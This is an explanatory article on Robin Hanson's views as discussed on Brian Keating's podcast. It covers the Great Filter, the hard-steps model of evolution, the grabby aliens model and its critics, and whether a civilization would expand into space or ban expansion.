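# Robin Hanson on "Into the Impossible": grabby aliens, the Great Filter and the case against AI doom

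## The interview, the Great Filter and the hard steps to intelligent life

Robin Hanson, an American economist at George Mason University, has written since the 1990s about why the universe looks empty of other civilizations and what that suggests about humanity's future. Brian Keating, a cosmologist at the University of California, San Diego, interviewed him on the podcast "Into the Impossible". They discussed grabby aliens (Hanson's term for civilizations that expand fast and visibly take over the space they reach), the Great Filter, the long-run future of civilizations, and Hanson's doubts about AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The episode's title, date and length are unconfirmed.

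Keating studies the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. His podcast, Big Bang Productions' *Into the Impossible With Brian Keating*, had 608 episodes in its feed by June 2026, most of them long interviews with scientists and writers. Hanson, an economist, has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science from Caltech, and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to a biography posted with *Existential Hope with Robin Hanson*.

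### Why an empty sky is a puzzle

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) trace the Fermi question to a lunch in 1950 in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. After talk of flying saucers, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The question is why we see no sign of a spacefaring species, here or elsewhere, in a universe so large and old. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in something like 100 million years, and the galaxy is around 10 billion years old, so a species that took to space travel early would have had ample time to reach Earth.

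Radio silence is a weak form of the puzzle. Mills and colleagues note that most astronomers who hunt for alien signals are not surprised to have found none, because they have searched so little of the space in which a signal could be. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) started from signs of aliens that would be harder to miss. He reasoned that descendants of ours who spread between the stars would compete for matter and energy and would rebuild what they found. They might surround a star with solar collectors, which would change its light, or take apart asteroids, planets and eventually stars. But Jupiter is still in one piece, and astronomers do very well at explaining stars and galaxies as dead matter. Whether civilizations would expand like this is open to dispute. If they would, then none of the billion trillion stars in the part of the universe whose past we can see has yet given rise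 to a lasting, visible expansion.

Hanson set that fact beside a rough list of what such an expansion requires:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. big-brained animals that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonization

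Biologists have plausible accounts of how each of the earlier steps could have happened, and technological optimists have one of how the last might follow. If all these accounts were right, the sky should be full of visible civilizations. So at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to become a civilization visible across space. It may be one nearly impossible step or several very unlikely ones.

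Humanity is at step eight, and the easier the earlier steps were, the worse its prospects look. If the improbable step was an early one, such as the first cell, humanity has already got past it and has no neighbours because almost nobody else did. If the first seven steps were all easy, a great many civilizations have reached our stage and every one has failed to spread.

Hanson named nuclear war and ecological collapse as dangers that might lie ahead, and other writers have since added advanced AI. He doubted that such dangers could make up most of the filter. Even if only one world in a million at our stage avoided destroying itself, that would account for only six of the roughly twenty-one powers of ten that need explaining. Theories in which civilizations mature, grow peaceful and lose interest in expansion have a similar problem, because they must hold for nearly every civilization.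 Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the part of the process that people understand least.

### Bad news from Mars

By this reasoning, finding evidence of past life on Mars would be a bad sign for our future, though most people would welcome it. In 1996 researchers reported signs of ancient single-celled life from Mars, a claim that many scientists came to doubt, and Hanson considered what it would mean if true. If life began separately on two neighbouring planets, the step from dead matter to single cells is probably easy, so it does little to explain why we see no aliens. The remaining steps would then have to explain more, and some of those lie ahead of us. But if a rock carried microbes from one planet to the other, life may have started only once, and the discovery would change little.

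Fossils of complex creatures would be even worse news, since they would rule out several past steps as the filter at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in a 2008 *Boston Globe* article, listed in *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, subtitled "Why finding fossils on Mars would be extremely bad news for humanity". Hanson applied the same logic to radio signals from other civilizations, so he considers every failed search for them mildly good news.

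A toy calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that only two steps could be the filter, the origin of life and the survival of technological civilizations, and that either one, if severe enough, would leave the sky empty. Before looking at the sky, someone gives a 50 percent chance that the origin of life is that severe and, independently, a 10 percent chance that survival is. The chance that neither is that severe is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, so the chance of an empty sky is 55 percent. After seeing an empty sky, this person should raise the chance that survival is that severe from 10 percent to 10/55, or about 18 percent. If life were then found to have arisen independently on Mars, the origin of life would be ruled out as the filter, and the chance for survival would rise to 100 percent. It would rise by less if other past steps could also be the filter.

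### Was the empty sky ever surprising?

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord raised the main objection in 2018, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Estimates of how many civilizations exist usually rest on the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of suitable planets by the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise, and by how long technology lasts. People put in a best guess for each factor, get a large number and wonder why we see no one else. But some of these factors are uncertain by many powers of ten. When the calculation uses the full range of uncertainty instead of single guesses, the average number of civilizations can be large even if there is a good chance that no others exist.

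As an extreme example, suppose life starts on either one planet in a thousand or one in 10^30, and the two rates are equally likely. Among 10^21 planets, the expected number with life is 5 × 10^17, yet the chance that none has life is about one half.

This makes Hanson's essay much less dramatic. He wrote that somebody's story about biology, astronomy or society had to be wrong, but in the view of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, none of those stories was ever certain enough for an empty sky to contradict it. There is still a filter, because the chance that a given star leads to a visible expansion is tiny whether or not anyone expected that.

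The empty sky is still a warning about our future, though it may be a much weaker one. In the toy calculation, an empty sky was the more likely outcome from the start, yet it nearly doubled the estimated risk to our survival. If we start with a 90 percent chance, instead of 50, that the origin of life is the severe step, the same empty sky raises that risk only from 10 percent to 11. Nobody yet knows how likely the origin of life is, so the second starting point is hard to rule out, and for anyone near it the empty sky alone is a poor reason for pessimism. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news from either starting point.

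### Hard steps and the power law

If much of the filter lies in the past, the dates of events on Earth might show traces of it. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found a way to look for them. According to Mills and colleagues, Carter started from the fact that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's roughly 10-billion-year life. Evolution and the burning of stars have no obvious connection, so it is odd that intelligence took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If evolution typically needed far less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a coincidence if the typical time happened to match the Sun's lifetime.

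Carter favored the view that intelligence typically needs far longer to appear than the Sun allows. If so, it never appears on nearly all planets. On the few where it does, it must appear before the star's time is up, and probably appears late. Observers exist only on those few planets, so they find that intelligence took roughly as long as their star allowed. This is a selection effect, a bias in what we observe that comes from the conditions needed for us to exist.

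A hard step is a necessary step towards advanced life that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter called such a step "against the odds within the allowed time" in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Easy steps happen soon after they become possible, so they can be left out of the calculation.

The central rule is that the chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as t to the power n, provided t is much shorter than the average wait for each step. Suppose one hard step has the same small chance of happening every year, with an average wait of A years. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/A). When t is much shorter than A, this is very nearly t/A, so doubling the time doubles the chance. If a second hard step has an average wait of B years, the chance of getting both by time t in either order is about t/A × t/B. The second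 step must come after the first, which is true in only half of those cases, so the chance falls to t²/(2AB). With n steps, only one of the n! possible orderings is right (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The chance is therefore about t to the power n, divided by n! and by all the average waits multiplied together, which are fixed.

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 (2^6) times as likely to produce intelligent life, and one that stays habitable for ten times as long is a million times as likely. This rule holds only while the habitable period is short compared with the expected waits for the steps, since no probability can exceed one. Hanson later relies on this steep increase when he claims that humanity has appeared surprisingly early, and the grabby aliens model builds on it.

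Hanson illustrated the timing of hard steps with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the two easiest locks take about their usual times, the third averages 0.20 hours, and the fourth and fifth average 0.24 hours each, with 0.24 hours left over. The 100-hour lock takes them no longer than the 10-hour lock, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. Similarly, on a planet with intelligent life, the hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced in time, however much they differ in difficulty, with a similar interval left before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

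### Counting the steps

The time left in the habitable period after intelligence appears gives one estimate of n, the number of hard steps. If each step and the remaining time have the same average length, intelligence should appear about n/(n + 1) of the way through the period. Carter put humanity halfway through the Sun's life, which fits one step, and he allowed two at most. His candidates were the genetic code and the last great advance in the brain.

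Later models of the Earth suggest that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, has only 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left. Mills and colleagues estimate that humanity is therefore 70 to 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable period, and the same calculation then gives two to four steps. Carter revised his count to five or six, as the title of his 2007 paper states. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) assumes four. The method is imprecise because it relies on a single planet and the intervals vary widely around their average.

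Hanson also estimated the number of hard steps from the fossil record. He read it as a series of major changes with comparable gaps between them, allowed for steps that left no fossils at the time, and arrived at a typical gap of 0.3 billion years and a total of seven to nine hard steps. He then added two one-off hurdles to about nine of these steps, a suitable planet at the start and survival at the end. If each of the eleven cuts the odds by a factor of a hundred, the combined factor is 10^22, so in a universe of 10^21 stars we would expect fewer than one to pass them all. The estimate also implied that Earth has about 0.3 billion years of habitability left. The newer models allow at least three times as much, which doesn't refute Hanson but does favour fewer steps.

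Mills and colleagues surveyed the hard steps other researchers have proposed and kept the five most popular: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex (eukaryotic) cells, many-celled animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these steps is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues grant that this fairly even spacing makes the hard-steps model more plausible.

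The even spacing may be weaker support than it looks. Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson had proposed even spacing as a mark of a hard step, so the way people choose candidates could explain some of the evenness in the popular list. The gaps are also, if anything, too regular. Their standard deviation is 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, less than half the average gap, while Hanson's calculation gives an expected value of at least 76 percent of the average. With so few gaps, the difference could easily be chance.

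### Luck, or waiting for the right conditions

Hanson himself saw one difficulty with the dates. Large complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time when oxygen built up in the air, which seems not to have happened until the iron in the oceans had oxidized. Cells that breathe oxygen could hardly have become widespread earlier, however lucky their ancestors had been. Mills and colleagues, a group of Earth scientists and astrophysicists, extend this kind of delay to the whole history of life in a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*. In their rival account there are no hard steps. Each transition became likely once the Earth's surface could support it, but the surface took billions of years to change enough. Humans came late because nothing like a human could have lived much earlier. This account offers a reason for the long delay, which Carter could not think of when he dismissed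 the idea that evolution is typically quick.

The rival account has to explain why each of the five transitions seems to have happened only once. Biologists tend to regard one-off events as flukes, whereas they regard image-forming eyes as likely because these evolved perhaps 40 separate times. Mills and colleagues answer that a likely event can leave a single trace. One of their examples is the origin of plants and algae, which descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Many biologists treated this event as unique until researchers recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such an amoeba had died out in the remote past, nobody would know that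 the event had happened twice.

The first success may also have prevented a second. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have crowded out later rivals before their chemistry worked. The bacteria's oxygen destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began, so life could no longer start on Earth. Other animals have many of the ingredients of human intelligence, including tool use and problem-solving, and our ancestors may have driven close competitors such as the Neanderthals to extinction.

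All this shows how the five steps could have been likely but does not establish that they were, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. *Paulinella* is significant evidence because it is a near-repeat of an event that was supposed to be unique. Nobody has found anything comparable for the origin of life, which is probably the step that matters most to the filter.

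Much also depends on whether the environmental changes happened by chance. Hanson treated the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms over half a billion years ago, as a double step in which a biological innovation had to wait for a random change in climate or continents. If such a change is rare, it adds one to n, just as a rare mutation does, and the power law still holds. But if the last condition for intelligent life depended on a process with a fixed schedule, as the oxidation of the oceans' iron might have, the chance of intelligent life would stay near zero until that process finished and then rise quickly, and no power of t would describe it. A fixed schedule also brings back a version of Carter's coincidence, because it is not obvious why the necessary changes on Earth should have taken most of the time that the Sun allows, but no longer.

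Mills and colleagues also write that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, but the connection seems looser than that. Hanson's inference requires only that the sky is empty and that some civilizations would visibly expand. Hard steps in biology are the most comfortable explanation for the empty sky. If creatures like us are the probable outcome on a planet like Earth, something else must be improbable. Planets with Earth's history may be extraordinarily rare, which would still put the filter in our past. Otherwise, civilizations like ours are common, and almost none of them expands into the space around it.

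## How the grabby aliens model works and what it predicts

We would also see an empty sky if civilizations are expanding but their light has not reached us yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds a model on this possibility. The model is also meant to explain human earliness, the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared much sooner than most advanced life would if nothing cut the process short.

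### Why humanity looks early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and most of its opportunities for life seem to be in the future. Only about 8 percent of the gas between the stars has turned into stars. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest red dwarfs, which are dim and burn slowly, last roughly 2,000 times as long as the Sun.

The power law for hard steps greatly increases this imbalance. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 100 billion years is 64 million (20^6) times as likely to produce advanced life as one that lasts 5 billion. If planets around red dwarfs can support life for most of their stars' lives, nearly all advanced life should appear there, long after today.

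Hanson and colleagues calculated what share of all advanced life would have appeared by today. For each date, they added up the chances of advanced life appearing on planets of every age, allowing for how many suitable stars had formed and how many of their planets were still habitable. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, the share is below 1 percent in nearly every version of the calculation.

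The puzzle shrinks if no planet stays habitable for that long. Hanson and colleagues say in their summary that over 99 percent of advanced life appears after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet lasts 50 billion years. Their detailed results are less extreme. With six hard steps and planets that last at most 10 billion years, up to 10.6 percent of advanced life would have appeared by now. With three steps and a limit of 15 billion years, the figure is up to 10 percent, and arriving in the first tenth is not very surprising.

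### A deadline for everyone else

The calculation assumes that early civilizations leave later ones free to appear. If some of them instead spread and will fill the universe within a few billion years, red dwarf planets that might have produced advanced life in a trillion years never will. Any civilization that appears in empty space, as ours did, must do so before the universe is full, and among those civilizations our arrival time may be quite ordinary. This selection effect applies whatever kind of planet the other civilizations come from.

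Loud aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet aliens fail at least one of these tests, so a civilization that stays at home for a billion years is quiet, and so is one that expands and soon dies out. A grabby civilization is a loud one in the simplified form that the model uses:

- Its frontier moves outwards at a constant speed, the same for all grabby civilizations.
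- The space it occupies looks clearly different from empty space.
- It appears at random, at a rate that follows the power law, but never inside another's territory.
- It lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

A grabby civilization also prevents advanced life like us from arising in its territory. Hanson and colleagues concede that it might tolerate newcomers, but the newcomers would know they were inside its territory, and we see no sign that we are.

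To simulate the model, Hanson and colleagues scattered 100 million candidate civilizations randomly through a block of space and drew their starting dates from the power law. They then deleted every candidate whose location an earlier civilization's frontier would already have reached. The survivors form a pattern of spheres that grow until they meet. The shape of this pattern depends only on the power, since changing the expansion speed only changes the distances between civilizations, and changing their rate of appearance only rescales times and distances together.

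### Three parameters and three observations

The power, n, comes from the history of life on Earth. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years, which hard steps should divide roughly evenly. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle value for n and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Mills and colleagues derive only two to four steps from the time remaining. Hanson and colleagues go higher partly because the power for a whole galaxy tends to exceed the power for a single planet.

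Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual for such a start. Today's date is then like a random draw from the starting dates of grabby civilizations, which fixes the rate to within a factor of about two. This holds even if we never expand. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity while standing on it, from how high you could jump, without jumping.

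Hanson infers the expansion speed from the fact that we see no expanding civilizations in the sky. If a civilization starts to expand a billion light years away, its first light reaches us after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At a tenth of the speed of light, its frontier takes ten billion years to arrive, so we could watch it grow for nine billion years. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the frontier arrives only about 110 million years after the first light.

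In the simulations, a grabby civilization typically appears when others already hold a third to a half of the universe, and any of their territories it can see usually look far larger than the full Moon. Almost every newcomer would see such territories if frontiers moved slowly. When frontiers move fast, a civilization close enough to see has usually arrived already, so newcomers appear mostly where no others are visible. We see none, which is very hard to reconcile with speeds below a third of the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

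### The estimates, and what they mean for SETI

On these figures, grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they could meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Two of the simulated cases show how much depends on the parameters. The ranges cover the middle half of grabby civilizations.

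| | n = 6, half the speed of light | n = 12, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Wait until meeting another (billion years) | 0.49 to 2.2 | 0.19 to 0.88 |
| Wait until seeing another (billion years) | 0 | 0 to 0.43 |

In the slower case, at least three-quarters of grabby civilizations can see another from the moment they start. We would be unusual in seeing none, so half the speed of light is better treated as a lower limit on their expansion speed than as a best guess.

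If grabby civilizations are this rare, quiet ones can be common only if very few of them ever turn grabby. The Milky Way has as many stars as about 1,000 of the average galaxies in these estimates, so one grabby civilization per 10 million average galaxies would mean one per 10,000 galaxies like ours. At that rate, for our galaxy to have held even one other quiet civilization, there must be about 10,000 quiet civilizations for each one that turns grabby. Hanson and colleagues reach the same figure in their simulations with n = 6. For another quiet civilization to be active in our galaxy now, the ratio must exceed 10 million if quiet civilizations last a million years on average, or 100 million if they last only 100,000 years.

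This is discouraging for SETI, the search for signals or other traces of alien civilizations. The more likely civilizations like ours are to become grabby, the fewer of them searchers should expect to find. If a typical one has one chance in a hundred of becoming grabby, the Milky Way has probably never held another civilization like ours. Searchers would have a better chance if aliens build beacons that keep working long after their makers have died.

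The astronomers David Kipping of Columbia University and Avi Loeb read the 10,000 figure as an estimate that humanity has at most one chance in 10,000 of becoming grabby. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replied that he and his co-authors give no such estimate. The low chance follows only if our galaxy has held other civilizations, and our chance could be high if it hasn't.

### Are red dwarf planets habitable?

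Kipping's simpler explanation for our early date is that creatures like us cannot evolve around red dwarfs. These stars are dim, so a planet must orbit close to one to be warm enough for life. Many such planets would keep one side permanently facing the star, and flares or a runaway greenhouse effect could strip or ruin their atmospheres. If these planets are excluded, our date is no longer being compared with most of the far future.

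Hanson and colleagues had already considered this and tried giving larger stars a strong advantage. It made only a modest difference, because the power law gives so much weight to long-lived planets. The puzzle goes away only if red dwarfs are almost entirely uninhabitable. The usual objections also depend on the assumption that life must follow a path much like Earth's. Planets covered by deep oceans seem to be common, and most of the listed problems would hardly affect them.

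Nobody has found life on an ocean world or around a red dwarf, so this reply shows only that the puzzle might be real. Hanson also concedes that it is modestly surprising that we orbit a star as large as the Sun. A deadline does not remove that surprise, since small stars already outnumbered large ones before it. He suggests that planets around small stars may support less biological activity, which would reduce their share of advanced life.

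If red dwarfs are uninhabitable, the model loses its main appeal, but grabby civilizations could still exist. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) studies a simpler model with no hard steps, in which self-spreading technology appears at a constant rate and makes the galaxies it reaches unavailable to new observers. If the technology can appear from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, it fills half the universe by today even if it has started in only one galaxy in a million. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Very few expanding civilizations would therefore be needed to set a deadline for new observers to appear, though this calculation is not evidence that any exist.

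### Does an early date need explaining?

Our date is surprising only if we should expect to be typical. Hanson and colleagues in effect treat humanity as a random draw from all civilizations at the same stage. This is a form of the self-sampling assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we had been picked at random from some group of observers who actually exist.

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and reported that even this rule does not lead to grabby civilizations in our future. Hanson describes and answers the work in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Cook's simplest example has equal numbers of planets that last 5 billion and 100 billion years. With one hard step, about one civilization in 21 arises on a short-lived planet, and with six, about one in 64 million does. We appeared after 4.5 billion years on a planet that will not last much longer, so in this example our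 date overwhelmingly favors a single hard step. With a single step, our date would be fairly ordinary even without any aliens.

Hanson agrees that few hard steps, or a short limit on how long planets stay habitable, would explain when we appeared, and offers the deadline as another explanation. He objects that Cook's main analysis starts from assumptions that already favor the first two. It assumes a median limit on planet lifetimes of about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the actual median lifetime at 5,000 billion. When Cook started from a median limit of 500 billion years instead, the evidence still lowered it to 7 billion. But 60 percent of the resulting probability was on cases with fewer than one grabby civilization per observable universe. That is too few to create a deadline, so short-lived planets are the only explanation left in those cases.

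This reply shows that many hard steps and long-lived planets are compatible if there is a deadline. It does not show that a deadline is the more likely explanation, and Cook's wider analysis found it less likely. Cook also objects to how Hanson and colleagues estimate n. They base it on what is typical of planets that last about as long as Earth, but then ask how typical humanity is among civilizations on planets of every kind. If the second group is the right one to use, our presence on a short-lived planet is itself evidence for a low n.

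The group could also consist of individual observers. An online essay, *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, disputes that whole civilizations are the natural thing to sample. If grabby civilizations have vastly more inhabitants than young ones, a randomly chosen observer would probably live in a grabby one, and the fact that we don't counts against the model. But the essay predicts that AI without feelings will replace most civilizations early on, in which case most observers would live in young ones.

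A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, favors theories on which more observers exist in exactly our situation. Civilizations that appear around red dwarfs in a trillion years don't change that number, so human earliness needs no explanation. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, counts this among the rule's advantages and uses the rule to make a different argument for expanding civilizations.

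In Olson's model, the share of the universe that is still free today is e^(−αv³s), where α is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and s is a constant that reflects the universe's expansion and history of planet formation. The number of civilizations in our position is proportional to α times this free share, so it rises with α until too little free space remains. In Kipping's simpler model, the number of civilizations like ours is greatest when 63 percent of the universe is full, not far above the 40 to 50 percent that Hanson and colleagues estimate.

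Before looking at the sky, Olson treats every power of ten for α as equally likely. The chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible to us is then 1 − v³, or 88 percent at half the speed of light and 27 percent at nine-tenths. Even so, an empty sky is not evidence of fast expansion under this assumption. The chance that nobody has reached us is e^(−αv³s), and the chance that we also see nobody on the way is e^(−α(1−v³)s). Their product is e^(−αs), which does not depend on speed. Any civilization that started where we could see it would by now be either visible or here, however fast it travelled, so we learn only that none started there.

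The case for high speed therefore also depends on grabby civilizations being common enough to hold much of the universe already. Hanson and colleagues infer this by treating our date in cosmic history as typical. If grabby civilizations are rare enough, we could see an empty sky even if they expand slowly.

The self-indication rule also favors slower expansion and, more worryingly for us, a lower chance that a civilization like ours ever expands. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, calculate that the rule divides the probability assigned to each possible expansion speed by the cube of that speed, and the probability assigned to each possible chance of becoming expansionist by that chance. Someone who began equally confident in a tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light would favor the slower speed by 729 to 1. Someone split evenly between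 a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a civilization like ours expands would favor the lower chance by 100 to 1. A complete search of the sky that found nobody would cancel the shift toward slower speeds, but the shift toward a lower chance of expanding would start to reverse only once humanity developed the technology to expand.

Olson considers the rule the weakest part of the argument. However little we know about α at the start, the rule narrows it to a range of about three powers of ten, which is a lot to learn from our own existence.

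### Would expansion be visible?

Inferences from the empty sky assume that we would notice a grabby civilization. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that expansion is more likely to rely on small machines that use little energy and leave few traces. A ten-kilogram probe at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could supply within hours. Surveys that look for waste heat from galaxy-wide industry would miss such probes.

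If Ivliev is right, the empty sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding within view, and the estimate of expansion speed loses its basis. Probes that leave living planets alone, as Ivliev expects, would not stop new civilizations from appearing, so they would set no deadline and could not explain why we are early. Machines that are hard to see from afar but prevent new life could still set a deadline.

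Ivliev thinks that old civilizations able to build hidden probes probably never arose within reach of the Solar System. The probes would take so few resources to build that any such civilization should have sent some here, and nobody has found one. But the search has hardly begun, and small, inactive objects could have lain on the Moon or among the asteroids for a very long time without our noticing.

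Kipping has the opposite complaint, that near-light speeds make the model impossible to test because aliens that fast would give almost no warning. Hanson answers that we will learn from our own engineering what speeds are feasible, long before we meet anyone. That would test one part of the model, but not whether grabby civilizations exist. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that distant galaxies offer a more direct test, since on this model they are a better place to look than nearby stars.

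Hanson and colleagues also allow that alien territory might look so similar to empty space that astronomers have overlooked it. In that case the frontiers could be slower, and many of them should already be in view. They would appear as long circular arcs across the sky, with the galaxies on one side looking slightly different from those on the other.

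## Whether humanity will expand or stay home

The grabby aliens model assumes that some civilizations expand, but it leaves open whether ours will. Hanson thinks our descendants will settle the question within ten million years, perhaps within a thousand. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he suggested that perhaps only one civilization in ten, or one in a hundred, chooses to expand while the rest stay quiet.

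### Why a civilization might forbid its own expansion

Hanson says that people once enforced norms only within foraging bands, but that many rules, such as those for aviation, nuclear power and medical experiments, are now similar almost everywhere. No central authority imposed these rules. He attributes their similarity to elites around the world, whose opinions converge because they want one another's respect. He expects this convergence to grow into something like world government over the coming centuries, and he thinks many people will like it because it could prevent wars, restrain business competition, limit population growth and keep our descendants' values close to ours.

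Colonies around other stars would threaten all of this. Hanson thinks one government could control the Solar System, since it could throw rocks at rebels near Neptune. But a colony 25 light years away would wait 50 years for an answer to any request for permission. Colonists would have to decide most things for themselves, and their settlements would compete. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, argued that selection would then shape behavior at the frontier. Those who settle new systems quickly and launch many successful ships leave the most descendants there, whatever the first settlers wanted. In time these descendants could become very strange to us, and powerful enough to return and contest control of Earth.

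A civilization that dislikes this prospect could ban interstellar departures. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, an *Overcoming Bias* post, Hanson points out that a single group that escapes and expands can defeat the ban, even if every earlier attempt was stopped, so enforcement requires a strong and lasting world government. The ban would also leave the civilization at a great disadvantage if grabby aliens arrived, but they are probably about a billion years away, and Hanson doubts that such a distant danger would have much influence on the decision.

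Hanson would regret the ban, because it would give up the chance to fill the nearest million galaxies with life. In a 2021 post collected in *Our Future*, he wrote that if we stayed home, grabby aliens who reached the Solar System might study our relics on the Moon or Mars for clues about other civilizations they could meet. He suggested that anyone who wasn't excited by this legacy should work out how to become grabby.

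More recently, in *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson named a stable, restrictive world government as the largest part of the Great Filter still ahead of us. He considers four possible outcomes for Earth:

- Fairly free expeditions leave and colonize other stars.
- A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilization arises in the half billion years that Earth has left for advanced life.
- Expeditions leave, but Earth controls them permanently.
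- A world government stops all expeditions and never falls.

He finds the third outcome very unlikely and the second hard to bring about. He thinks civilization would return within 100,000 years of a nuclear war, so the war would delay expansion rather than act as a filter. One reader of *Overcoming Bias* was less confident, arguing that a second civilization would find the easily extracted oil gone and might never reach space. Another replied that it could industrialize using hydroelectric dams and aluminum wires, since aluminum is too abundant to run out.

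A government that never falls would allow no second attempt at expansion, but it would explain only a small part of why the sky looks empty. Hanson's 1998 essay measured the filter against the number of stars, but the newer post uses about 10^24 planets, which makes the whole filter roughly 24 powers of ten. If one civilization in a hundred avoids such a government, these governments account for only two of those powers.

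### Can colonists carry the rules with them?

Despite the delay in messages, a government might control distant expeditions by sending machines with each one to enforce its rules on the spot.

JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, gives a reason to want this. Some disasters could spread from one colony to a whole galaxy. Examples are self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy all matter as it spread at the speed of light. The risk grows with the number of colonies and with time. If each of a million colonies has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, the chance of at least one within a million years is 63 percent. JordanStone concludes that effective governance may have to be in place before the first ship leaves. This could be a network of superintelligent AI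 systems that share goals and watch every settlement, each able to act without waiting for the others. The argument depends on whether such disasters are physically possible, and JordanStone gives vacuum decay a 50 percent chance of being possible.

Such a network would need to keep its goals for a very long time. Forethought's analysis of AI and lock-in argues that it could, because digital systems do not age or die as human rulers do, and they can store many copies of their instructions and use the intact ones to correct errors. Hanson disputes this kind of argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill. He argues that cities and firms can outlive their members but their values still change, and that software rots in practice even though it could last forever in principle.

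Much software rots because the systems around it change, which is less of a problem for a machine that enforces one narrow rule. But the colonists would also change, and some would look for ways around the rule. A machine that never learns may eventually fail to recognize a violation, but if it learns, it may come to interpret the rule differently. Nobody has shown that a machine can avoid both problems for millions of years. In a 2022 post about alien wars, Hanson allows that some grabby civilizations might govern themselves well enough to tax their interiors and send resources to a distant border.

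Losing control might also matter less than it seems. A post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines a civilization that fills star systems with happy lives, next to one that cares only about expanding as fast as possible. If launching the next wave of ships takes only a small part of a system's resources, the first civilization could expand almost as fast as the second and use the rest for good lives.

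Hanson also expects competition to produce some traits that many people would welcome. He says humans care roughly half as much about each successive generation because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. With 30-year generations, that is a discount of about 2.3 percent a year. He predicts that evolution will eventually favor descendants who do not discount the future at all.

The political theorist Daniel Deudney has the opposite worry to Hanson's: that expansion into space will lead to totalitarian governments and interplanetary war. Crawford answers in *Brightening the Skies* that a federal system could reduce these dangers by combining strong common institutions with local self-government. That is plausible within the Solar System, where messages take hours, but members of an interstellar federation would wait years or decades for each other's votes.

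### Is one defector enough?

Hanson argues that if a thousand independent political units share the Solar System, interstellar colonization will happen as soon as any one of them is able and willing to start it. This is convincing for the first departure, but expansion also requires the colonies to found more colonies. A reader of *Overcoming Bias* applied the reproduction number, used in the study of epidemics, to this process. Expansion can continue without limit if each colony founds more than one other on average, but if the average is 0.9, the first colony leads to an expected total of only ten, itself included, before the process dies out.

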